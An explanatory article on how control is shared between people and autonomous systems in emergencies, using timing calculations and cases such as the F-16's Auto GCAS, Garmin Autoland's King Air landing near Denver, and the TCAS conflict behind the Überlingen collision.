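# Human override of autonomous systems in emergencies

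## Emergency decisions, time limits and the ways control can be shared

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Some follow fixed rules, as a simple autopilot does, and others rely on machine learning. Both kinds now make or influence decisions in aircraft, cars, reactors and weapons. A person overrides such a machine by stopping, replacing or reversing what it is doing. A machine can also override a person by stopping or replacing what the person is doing. Engineers and regulators have argued for decades over whether the person or the machine should have final authority in an emergency.

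On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen. Its emergency system took over, chose an airport near Denver and landed the plane there. The two pilots were conscious throughout and decided to leave the system engaged while they watched it, according to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). On the same day, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in the streets while they waited for remote staff to confirm what they should do. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a sudden backlog of such requests.

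### What counts as an emergency decision

An emergency decision is a choice that a person or machine must make before a known or estimated deadline, after which it is too late to prevent serious harm. The deadline usually falls before the accident. A driver, for example, must brake early enough to stop before the point of impact. The time available therefore runs from the first sign of danger to the last moment at which action still helps. In many emergencies, people can only guess when that moment will come. A crew with a fire on board does not know how long the control cables will last.

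In the self-published essay *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, Harel defines an emergency as having a deadline, a complicated recovery and a critically short time before the accident. This would exclude a driver simply braking hard, and probably a slow leak that leaves hours to respond. The wider definition, which requires only a deadline, includes both, since people can still miss a deadline that is hours away.

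### Four arrangements of control

Most of the ways a person and a machine can share an emergency decision fall into four arrangements, which differ mainly in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | The person's part | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides and acts, with the machine's recommendation in view | No action follows |
| Approval | Says yes or no to an action that the machine has prepared | The machine waits |
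| Veto | Can stop an action that the machine will otherwise carry out | The machine acts |
| No effective veto | Learns of the action too late to stop it | The machine acts |

A machine can switch between these arrangements. Waymo's cars drive themselves most of the time, but at some of the dark traffic signals they in effect needed human approval to proceed, and they stayed stopped when no answer came. The King Air flew under a veto, with its pilots ready to take back the controls. They did not, so the aircraft landed itself.

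Requiring a person's approval before the machine acts guards against wrong actions, but the machine must wait for an answer. If the machine instead acts unless a person vetoes the action, a slow or absent person does not hold it up, but a wrong action goes ahead whenever nobody is paying attention. The better choice depends on whether doing nothing is dangerous in the situation.

A veto button works only if the person has time to understand what the machine is about to do and press the button, so the same control panel can provide an effective veto in a slow emergency but not in a fast one. For example, if the machine acts one second after announcing its next action, a person who needs three seconds to understand the announcement cannot stop it in time.

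In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer scale with ten levels. In the version later authors usually reproduce, the machine offers no help at level 1. At level 5 it needs the person's approval to act, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto an action, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

### Four stages that a designer can automate separately

A decision has several stages, and a machine can do some of them and leave the rest to people, but scales of this kind treat the decision as a single task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely.

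Defibrillators, which treat some kinds of cardiac arrest with an electric shock, show how people and machines can share control in different ways. With a manual hospital model, a clinician reads the heart rhythm on a display, decides whether to give a shock and presses the button. A semi-automatic model, such as one on the wall of a railway station, analyses the rhythm and determines whether a shock is advisable, and a bystander only has to press the button. A fully automatic model delivers the shock itself after a warning to stand clear. Cruise control in a car is nearly the opposite of the semi-automatic defibrillator, because the driver chooses the speed and the machine maintains it.

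Saying that "a person is in control" is therefore vague unless the stage is specified. The bystander at the station makes no judgement about the heart, but can still refuse to press the button if the patient sits up and starts talking, which is information the machine may lack. By contrast, a person who decides based on a machine's analysis carries any error in it into the decision, and may have no way of spotting the error.

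Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Models of this kind have been less successful at predicting how operators will behave. In an exchange with David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may fail to describe operators in complex systems, and that their predictions often do not match what observers see there. This is a good reason not to use the models to predict how a person will perform, but their stages are still useful for describing a design, since they show which part of the job the person has kept.

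### The time test

A person can help in an emergency only if the time required is no longer than the time available. The time required has four parts:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time available

In an invented example, a driverless delivery van with a supervisor on board is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) when a fallen tree comes into view 80 metres ahead. If the brakes slow the van by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop (20² ÷ (2 × 5)), so braking must start within the first 40 metres, which the van covers in 2 seconds. The supervisor might need 1 second to look up, 1.5 seconds to see that the van is not slowing, 0.5 seconds to decide and 0.5 seconds to reach the pedal. After those 3.5 seconds, the tree is only 10 metres away, and the van hits it at about 17 metres per second, not much slower than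 if nobody had braked. An automatic brake that reacts in 0.3 seconds would stop the van 34 metres short of the tree.

Suppose the cooling fails on a chemical storage tank. The contents are 20 degrees below the temperature at which the tank may burst, and they warm by 1 degree a minute, so the operator has 20 minutes if the remedy works at once. The operator needs 2 minutes to pick out the alarm among others, 8 to confirm that a pump has stopped and that the thermometer is working, 3 to decide between a spare pump and emptying the tank, and 4 to walk to the right valve. This takes 17 minutes, so the plant can work by approval, which would have been useless in the van. But if a different alarm keeps the operator busy for the first 5 minutes, the total rises to 22 minutes, which is 2 minutes too long.

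The margin between the time available and the time an operator needs therefore matters more than the length of the emergency. If the time available equals what the median operator needs, about half of operators will respond too late, so the design has to allow for responses that are slower than typical. An operator may be tired or handling two alarms at once, and a remote adviser may have a queue of other vehicles.

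Calculations of whether a person or a machine would do better overall can also account for lateness. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) describe an analysis by Sheridan and Parasuraman that compared the expected value of human and automatic decisions by accuracy alone, and a related 1999 analysis by Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, that added the window of time after an abnormal event within which somebody must act. In Inagaki's model, the machine should take control when the person cannot respond effectively within that window. Parasuraman and Byrne give the example of an engine failure just before V1, the speed beyond which a pilot can no longer count on stopping on the remaining runway.

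A time limit can make a machine the better choice even when a person has better judgement. Suppose that the person picks the right action 95 times in 100 and the machine only 80 times in 100, but the machine always answers in time and the person does so in 60 per cent of cases. The person then succeeds in 57 per cent of emergencies (0.60 × 0.95) and the machine in 80 per cent. To do better than the machine, the person would have to answer in time in more than about 84 per cent of cases (0.80 ÷ 0.95). This assumes that all failures are equally bad, but often they are not, because a wrong action may do more harm than a late one.

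The time a person needs to take over also depends on what they were doing before the emergency. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, warns that operators need to be actively involved to respond to emergencies, and that less involvement may lengthen their response times. Aerospace America quoted Professor Amy Pritchett as saying that "human operators are poor monitors" and that designers still expect them to detect subtle problems and take over instantly, often in situations they rarely practise. So a machine that takes on more of the routine work may lengthen the time its supervisor needs when something goes wrong. A design that gives an alert volunteer in a simulator enough time to take over could give too little to a driver who has spent three uneventful hours on the road.

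More time does not always help. In October 1996 the pilots of Aeroperú Flight 603 had about 29 minutes between take-off from Lima and the crash. Maintenance workers had left adhesive tape over the static ports, small openings in the fuselage that supply the air pressure for height and speed readings. The pilots were flying at night over the sea with false readings and contradictory alarms, so in terms of the test, no amount of time would have been enough to understand the problem. They tried to return to the airport but, in Harel's account, could not keep control without reliable readings, and all 70 people on board died.

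The step of acting can also fail if the control does not work or the person does not recognise what state it is in. In 1967 the captain of the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* tried to steer by hand away from a reef off Cornwall. Harel writes that the crew had mistakenly selected an unfamiliar steering mode, and the wheel no longer moved the rudder.

### What else decides who should act

When a person cannot act in time, the choice is between the machine's action and no action. When either could act in time, the choice between them needs another basis. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists some traditional answers: give each job to whichever party does it better, automate everything a machine can do, or choose the most economical division of work. He finds these inadequate by themselves, and his chapter deals with sharing and trading control, in which the person and machine work together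 or hand over to each other as the situation changes. Such handovers need criteria, and four seem to matter most.

Who should have control in an emergency depends partly on who has the better information. A tank's thermometers can register a rise of half a degree that no operator could feel, but the operator may smell a leak for which the plant has no sensor. If the operator and the automated system both depend on the same faulty instrument, as in the Aeroperú cockpit, transferring control between them helps little.

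Machines also do best in emergencies that their designers anticipated and tested for. Plants and aircraft keep human operators for unexpected situations, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in the early 1980s that operators lose practice at the tasks automation normally performs. Harel adds that people under stress tend to fall back on training that suits normal operation. An unforeseen emergency is therefore hard for both people and machines, which weakens the case for human control. But Pritchett pointed out that most autonomous systems cannot detect when they have reached their limits and signal for help, so a machine outside its design conditions may continue to operate as normal.

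How control should be shared also depends on whether the action can be undone. An automatic brake that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian jolts the passengers and may cause a minor rear-end collision. Engineers call this a nuisance activation, an automatic intervention or alarm when there was no danger. The launch of a missile at the wrong target cannot be undone. When an action is reversible, the machine can act at once and a person can review it afterwards, which in effect gives the person minutes to decide instead of two seconds. The argument for prior approval is much stronger for irreversible actions, provided there is time to give it.

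Finally, some decisions require someone to weigh values. Suppose the tank operator can save three workers by releasing gas that the wind would carry towards a village. Better sensors would show how many people the gas might reach, but not how much risk the villagers should bear to save the workers. Most people would want someone accountable to make that choice. In a two-second emergency nobody has time to deliberate, but people have already weighed the values, months or years earlier, when a designer wrote the rule and somebody approved it.

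These criteria can conflict when an emergency is both too fast for a person and outside anything the designers foresaw. One response is a fallback, an action the machine takes automatically when it cannot continue and nobody takes over, such as stopping the vehicle. A good fallback gives a person time to understand the situation. But an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a stationary car can block a fire engine. Harel proposes that automation should override a human decision only when immediate action is essential to prevent an accident. This meets the time criterion but is incomplete, because a machine with a false reading will also act immediately.

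Accidents and rescues give evidence on how these criteria work in practice, although Harel remarks that the lessons of the five transport accidents he examined seem to contradict each other. Three questions are worth putting to them:

- When should a design keep or restore human judgement, and when does a person's intervention make the outcome worse?
- Does trust calibration, the match between how far a person relies on a machine and how reliable it is in the situation at hand, improve the decisions that the two make together?
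- Where failure kills, is the most advanced technology the safest choice?

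## Aircraft systems that take control from the pilot

A fighter pilot who turns too hard can lose consciousness within seconds, because the turn drains blood from the brain. A pilot can also become disoriented and mistake a steep dive for level flight. Either way, an undamaged aircraft may hit the ground, an accident known as controlled flight into terrain. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

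The US Air Force first tried six different warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flying hour did not change, the programme manager Amy Burns told Air Force Magazine. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and the warnings often came so early that conscious pilots ignored them or switched them off. In September 2014 the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls and pulls the aircraft up. The F-35A followed in 2019, according to Lockheed Martin (2019), which makes both aircraft.

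The Air Force could have had the system much sooner. Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery* that it worked fully by the early 1990s, but that the Air Force halted the programme based on accident data. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003 and found that the analysis left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. He added the hours and concluded that most deaths in fighters happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, and that few resulted from combat or mechanical faults.

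### How Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft

The system follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning. A recovery goes through these steps:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation show where the aircraft is on the map.
2. The software scans the terrain ahead and reduces it to a side-on profile, keeping only the highest point at each distance.
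3. It continuously predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if a recovery began almost immediately. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, divides this prediction into a short delay, the manoeuvre itself and the climb afterwards.
4. As the danger grows, two chevrons (arrow-shaped marks) move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display, and a warning sounds.
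5. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

Nothing in this sequence measures whether the pilot is conscious. The trigger is the predicted path.

The pilot can still override the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists among its requirements that the pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, choose the level of protection, turn the system off and start a recovery by hand. The manual start helps a pilot who realises they are disoriented. A conscious pilot can also add to the automatic manoeuvre. According to Air Force Magazine, the first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic pull-up would have.

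### Why the system acts at the last moment

The designers ranked three requirements. The first is to do no harm, so the system must not put the aircraft out of control or exceed what the pilot's body can take. The second is not to impede the pilot, who has to be able to fly low, use weapons and manoeuvre in combat. The third is to prevent collisions, even though that is the system's purpose.

The ranking determines which requirement takes priority when they conflict. If a part that supports Auto GCAS has failed, the system must not start a recovery, even if the aircraft seems about to crash, because a false position or height could trigger a violent, unnecessary manoeuvre. It must also stay inactive during landings, when the aircraft is meant to approach the ground. The designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes so that it would cause very few.

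The developers ran flight tests to find out what pilots would regard as interference. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho et al., 2015) reports that pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions, pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and then rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The time between a pilot's comfort limit and the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground is called the nuisance budget.

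Burns put the pilots' limit at about 1.5 seconds, and her team set the system to activate with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. Skoog explains in slides why the team measured time rather than height. An aircraft diving at 200 metres per second loses 300 metres of height in 1.5 seconds, but one descending at 20 metres per second loses only 30. An alarm set at a fixed height would therefore sound too late in the steep dive or needlessly in the shallow descent.

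Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot, gave Aviation Today (2018) a different explanation of the 1.5 seconds, describing it as the last point at which an alert pilot could prevent a crash. The flight tests fit Burns's account better, because they measured when pilots chose to pull up, not the last moment they could have done so in time.

An alert pilot hardly ever gets within 0.8 seconds of the last moment when the aircraft can recover, so one who does is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. If the system took control earlier, it would interrupt many pilots who were flying low on purpose. But waiting leaves little margin for error, since a recovery that begins with a quarter of a second to spare depends on accurate map and position data.

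Nuisance activations limit how much protection a design can offer, because pilots switch off a system that interrupts them needlessly. They are also hard to eliminate. In tests of a ground-collision avoidance system for small civil aircraft, more than 30 per cent of flights included nuisance activations, and the problem was worst around airports. Engineers without access to classified research have little to copy from. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports finding no unclassified study with a complete design that meets all the requirements.

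### The record in service

On 5 May 2016, a trainee from an allied country blacked out during a turn of more than 8 g while flying an F-16 over the American Southwest. The aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, repeatedly radioed him to recover. According to Shapiro, the trainee was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft automatically rolled upright and climbed.

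The trainee, call sign Ocho, later described the incident to the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base. According to Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, he woke to the word "recover", was confused for a second, saw the ground coming up and pulled. Auto GCAS had already begun to roll the aircraft.

A radio call can be enough when the aircraft is higher. In December 2025 a Taiwanese F-16V pilot blacked out at 20,000 feet and fell to 6,000 before a wingman's calls woke him, NOWnews reported in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). Taiwan's F-16s did not yet have Auto GCAS, and demands to install it quickly were renewed after another F-16 crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026. A former instructor warned against blaming that crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and could not have worked if that computer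 had failed.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents (*Auto GCAS*). More recently, the head of its Israeli subsidiary said the system had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel's F-16s would receive it, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, gives an older count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s, and it has already saved more than that.

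Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. The evidence that the system saved the pilots is strong for two who blacked out over Nevada in 2020. Both woke during the pull-up and helped, but the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that their own actions would have come too late (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*).

The number of saves is disputed for the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system that relies on a preset height and does not scan the terrain. EurAsian Times reported in *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* that the Safety Center credits it with three saves, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one. In one disputed case, the system only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered by himself, but the Safety Center counted it because he had not realised how low he was. Any tally of saves also leaves out flights on which the system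 intervened needlessly, so it cannot show the full balance of benefit and harm.

### What pilots think of it

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it protects only those who leave it on. Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards. The pilots cared most that the system did not activate falsely. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen for themselves, and a manoeuvre like the one they would have flown. The chevrons helped them anticipate when it would act.

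The same researchers saw a risk that pilots might use the chevrons, which show exactly how close the aircraft is to an automatic recovery, to fly lower and more aggressively than before. This would be overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It would also undermine the design, which assumes that pilots fly as they did without the system. The possibility came up in interviews, which could not show how often it happens.

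The fifteen test pilots were also an unusual group because they knew the system far better than most of its users do. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) later interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots in the first year of a longer study. In a separate online survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, those who found the system more useful also reported using it more. This is consistent with the test pilots' answers, but such a survey cannot establish whether a good opinion of the system leads pilots to use it or using it improves their opinion. None of these studies compared pilots' trust with how well they and the machine performed together, so they provide better evidence about acceptance than about safety.

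Aircraft makers have been harder to convince than pilots. Flynn predicted in 2018 that airliners would soon have such a system. Boeing replied that it saw no economic or safety benefit. It also said its philosophy was to keep the pilot in full control during a pull-up, though its 737 MAX already carried MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. Airbus had looked into the idea and was not pursuing it. Military use is still spreading. The US Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

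### Garmin Autoland and the King Air

Autoland, the system that landed the King Air near Denver in December 2025, takes over for the rest of the flight. Its maker, Garmin, built it with the 1999 crash of a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart in mind. The jet lost cabin pressure and flew on for almost four hours with an unresponsive crew before it crashed, killing all six people on board. More than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now have Autoland (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

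A passenger or pilot can start the system by pressing a button. It also starts automatically if nobody has touched the controls for some time, or after a loss of cabin pressure. It chooses an airport based on runway length, wind, rain, terrain and other factors. It then flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

On 20 December, a King Air was climbing through 23,000 feet when it rapidly lost pressure. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. A separate Garmin function began an emergency descent, and then Autoland activated. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* explains that Autoland activates when the pilots do not intervene during the descent. The system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport and flew towards it over high ground at 18,000 feet.

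A synthetic voice then falsely announced "pilot incapacitation" on the emergency frequency and the airport's tower frequency. A pilot flying nearby told AIN that he also heard a man on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. The tower controllers heard only the synthetic voice and treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio. They cleared the airspace and closed the airport shortly before it landed.

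Autoland's design may explain the crew's silence, which puzzled many people at first. According to The Air Current, another pilot in the area recorded one of the King Air's crew saying that they could use only the emergency frequency. Someone else on the radio said the crew could not change frequency without cancelling Autoland.

A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time, as King Air Magazine notes in *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. Pressing the autopilot disconnect button cancels it, and whoever presses the button must then fly the aircraft. Garmin's engineers worried that frightened passengers might press it by mistake, so they designed the touchscreen to keep passengers' hands away from the button. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the system had to work even if the pilots could do nothing. The company gave less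 thought to what a conscious pilot would want, such as control of the radio.

### Should the pilots have taken back control?

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, defended its crew, who were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. It also pointed out that the system was all-or-nothing, so the crew could not keep some of its functions and turn off the rest. It said they were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. US rules let a pilot in command deviate from any regulation as far as an emergency requires. A crew short of oxygen can lose judgement without noticing, which is a good reason to leave a working autopilot alone until they understand the danger.

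Critics base their argument on Autoland's intended use, which the flight manual supplement for this King Air limits to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA accepts that a partially incapacitated pilot may use it, but the operator denied that its pilots were incapacitated. Regulators also certified Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners, because the alternative was an aircraft with nobody to fly it. Straub said the chance of a good outcome is "really quite low" once a crew is lost.

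Whether Autoland makes a flight safer depends on who else could land the aircraft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Autoland crashed once in 1,000 uses and two fit pilots crashed once in 100,000 manual landings. Autoland would be 100 times more dangerous than those pilots, but still an enormous improvement for passengers whose only pilot had collapsed. Pilots who monitor the system can reduce the risk by taking over when it goes wrong, but only if they recognise the fault in time. The manual supplement gave this crew little help because it describes the system only in outline. For example, it does not mention that Autoland cannot go around (break off a bad approach and try again).

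A commenter on Ryan's article *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* made the most detailed case against the crew. The commenter wrote that Autoland kept the depressurized aircraft at 18,000 feet over mountains for ten minutes, when lower ground to the west would have allowed a much faster descent. The commenter saw a "moral hazard" in pilots giving up their role too soon, but conceded that engaging Autoland might make sense in case the crew passed out. Flight data published by AOPA in *King Air autolands in Colorado* confirm that the aircraft levelled off at 18,000 feet. But the commenter did not know what ice or cloud the pilots could see to the west, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current covered the dispute.

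The decision to leave Autoland engaged looks easiest to defend in the first few minutes, when the pilots had just put on their masks and could not be sure of staying conscious. It is harder to defend near the airport, when the aircraft was descending into breathable air and Autoland, which could not go around, still had to land. But taking over that late would also have been risky, because the pilots would have had to take control in the middle of the approach. The safe landing does not show that the decision was right, since one success is compatible with a wide range of failure rates.

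The FAA opened an investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, said it was gathering information to decide whether the event qualified for an NTSB investigation. Neither agency appears to have published a finding.

There is still a strong case for Autoland when the pilot is incapacitated, the emergency it was built for, because few passengers could count on landing safely themselves. A passenger did so in 2024 after the pilot of another King Air, a C90A, suffered a fatal cardiac arrest in flight, as AIN reported in *NTSB: Passenger Safely Lands King Air C90A* (2026).

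### Less than a second and a quarter of an hour

A pilot does not have time to veto an Auto GCAS recovery before it begins. The system leaves the pilot 0.25 to 0.8 seconds, less than the second Ocho spent confused after waking. Pilots use their judgement earlier, when they decide to leave the system on, and test pilots used theirs years before, when they showed how close to the ground was too close. A pilot who is awake can still interrupt the recovery once it has begun.

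The King Air crew had far longer to cancel. The tower first mentioned the emergency at 2.05 p.m. and the aircraft landed at about 2.19, so they had at least 14 minutes. That gave them enough time to compare the options and a real power of veto.

The two systems also rely on different evidence that a pilot needs help. Auto GCAS waits until the aircraft is somewhere an alert pilot would almost never take it. In the King Air, the trigger was the loss of cabin pressure, which can make a crew lose consciousness but leaves them fit to fly if they put on masks quickly. Pressure loss is therefore weaker evidence of incapacity, but waiting for better evidence could be fatal if the pilots are losing consciousness.

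The effects of a mistaken activation also differ. In a fighter, the aircraft climbs unnecessarily for a few seconds, and the system then returns control automatically. Autoland keeps control until the engines stop or somebody cancels it, and in Colorado it sent controllers a false message that the pilot was incapacitated for much of that time. A crew that wanted Autoland to keep flying could not also speak to the tower. Garmin has said that it will use lessons from activations to improve the system. One useful change would be a button that lets conscious pilots use the radio and stops the incapacitation message while the autopilot continues to fly.

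## When a collision warning and an air traffic controller give opposite orders

Auto GCAS and Autoland each control a single aircraft, but avoiding a mid-air collision takes two crews, who usually do not talk to each other and must not choose the same direction. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a backup in case the controllers fail. Europe requires it on civil turbine aircraft that carry more than 19 passengers or weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off, according to FAA slides from 2024. Standard TCAS only gives instructions, and the pilots have to carry them out.

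### How TCAS coordinates two crews

TCAS does not depend on the controller or on ground radar. A computer on board sends radio interrogations to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply automatically. The delay before the reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply itself contains the other aircraft's height. The computer uses repeated replies to work out how fast the aircraft are approaching each other, and recalculates the time left every second:

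time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the collision over Überlingen, gives the TCAS warning times for flight above 20,000 feet. At 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach, the crew hears "traffic, traffic", a traffic advisory that prompts them to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft are still going to pass too close in height, the crew hears a resolution advisory such as "climb, climb", which works as an order despite its name. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio so that they order one crew to climb and the other to descend.

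Pilots should start to respond within 5 seconds, and an aircraft in level flight needs about 3 more to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute. That leaves about 27 seconds, in which each aircraft climbs or descends nearly 700 feet. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass about 1,400 feet apart, but if both go the same way at the same rate, the gap does not grow.

### The Überlingen collision

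On the night of 1 July 2002, a single controller in Zurich was responsible for all of the centre's airspace, including the part of southern Germany around Überlingen. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians were changing the computer system, so the controller's radar screen could not show its usual visual collision alert. They had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup had a fault.

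The controller then had to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen from a different desk, on a different frequency. The controller moved between the two desks and tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen. Meanwhile, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call Zurich, but could not get through.

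BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders and the TCAS memory.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts to order a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the pilot begins to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the pilot obeys about 2 seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats his order; the crew acknowledges it | Descending |
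| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | Descending | Crew reports "TCAS descent"; the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

TCAS issued its orders at the right time. The aircraft were then 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.2 miles per second, which left 35 seconds before a collision. They collided 36 seconds after the orders.

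The Tupolev's crew noticed that the two orders conflicted. A pilot who had no duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS order was to climb, and the instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The pilot at the controls pulled back slightly, and the descent stopped steepening. A second later the controller repeated his order to descend, and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

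All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Simulations by Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, showed that the first TCAS orders would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The controller's order might also have worked if the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed that far below the Boeing. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS.

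The rules in force did not settle which order had priority. One international document warned pilots never to manoeuvre against a TCAS order, while another preserved their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's operations manual called the crew's own lookout and the controller's instructions the most important protection against collisions and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide likewise called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but told pilots to follow its orders even against a controller's clearance. A European leaflet from 1998 already clearly told pilots to follow TCAS when the two conflict, but it was only guidance.

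### The near collision over Japan

The same conflict had arisen 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing out of Tokyo towards the path of a DC-10 from the same airline. A trainee controller meant to order the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number. The 747's captain began to descend and kept descending after TCAS ordered him to climb. The DC-10's crew also descended, as their own TCAS had ordered.

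It was daylight, and the pilots could see each other's aircraft. The 747 dived under the DC-10 at the last moment and missed it by little more than 100 metres. The manoeuvre injured about 100 people on board. The Japanese investigators published their report in July 2002, after the Überlingen collision.

The trainee controller in Japan instructed the wrong aircraft, and the Zurich controller noticed the conflict too late. In both cases, the crew who followed the controller could not have known that the other crew was following TCAS.

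### Why crews now obey TCAS

International procedures changed in 2003. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, now requires pilots to follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and to notify the controller at once.

The argument for the rule is that two crews need to choose opposite directions within seconds, without consulting each other, so they need to take their orders from the same source. TCAS is the better source, even if its judgement is no better than a controller's, because it issues both orders almost simultaneously. A controller has to speak to one crew at a time and may be on another frequency. The Zurich radar picture was also updated only every 12 seconds, while TCAS recalculated every second.

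The rule also requires the controller to stop giving an aircraft instructions that contradict a TCAS manoeuvre once the pilot reports it. In 2002 compliance depended on the controller hearing the report, because nobody had yet activated the function that would have sent TCAS orders to the ground automatically.

Obeying TCAS does not protect a crew if the crew of the other aircraft disobeys. At Überlingen, the Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS and died in the collision. TCAS can reverse its orders when the situation changes, but the version in use then did not do so while the two aircraft descended together at almost the same height. According to Eurocontrol's analysis for BFU, a modification developed before the accident would have reversed the orders and kept the aircraft far enough apart, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed the reversed order.

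A revised version of the modification to correct this weakness was proposed in 2004, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped to test the TCAS logic. Better reversal logic became part of TCAS version 7.1, whose standards American and European bodies approved in 2008, according to SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1*. Europe did not require the new version on all the aircraft covered by its rule until December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

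TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, and it relies on the height that the other aircraft reports. A false height, like the ones on the Aeroperú flight, could mislead both computers. An airliner normally carries only one TCAS computer, and the rules in 2002 allowed it to fly for up to ten days with the system out of order. Some crews fly with the orders disabled. SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports an average of 50 aircraft a day operating in a mode that gives only traffic advisories.

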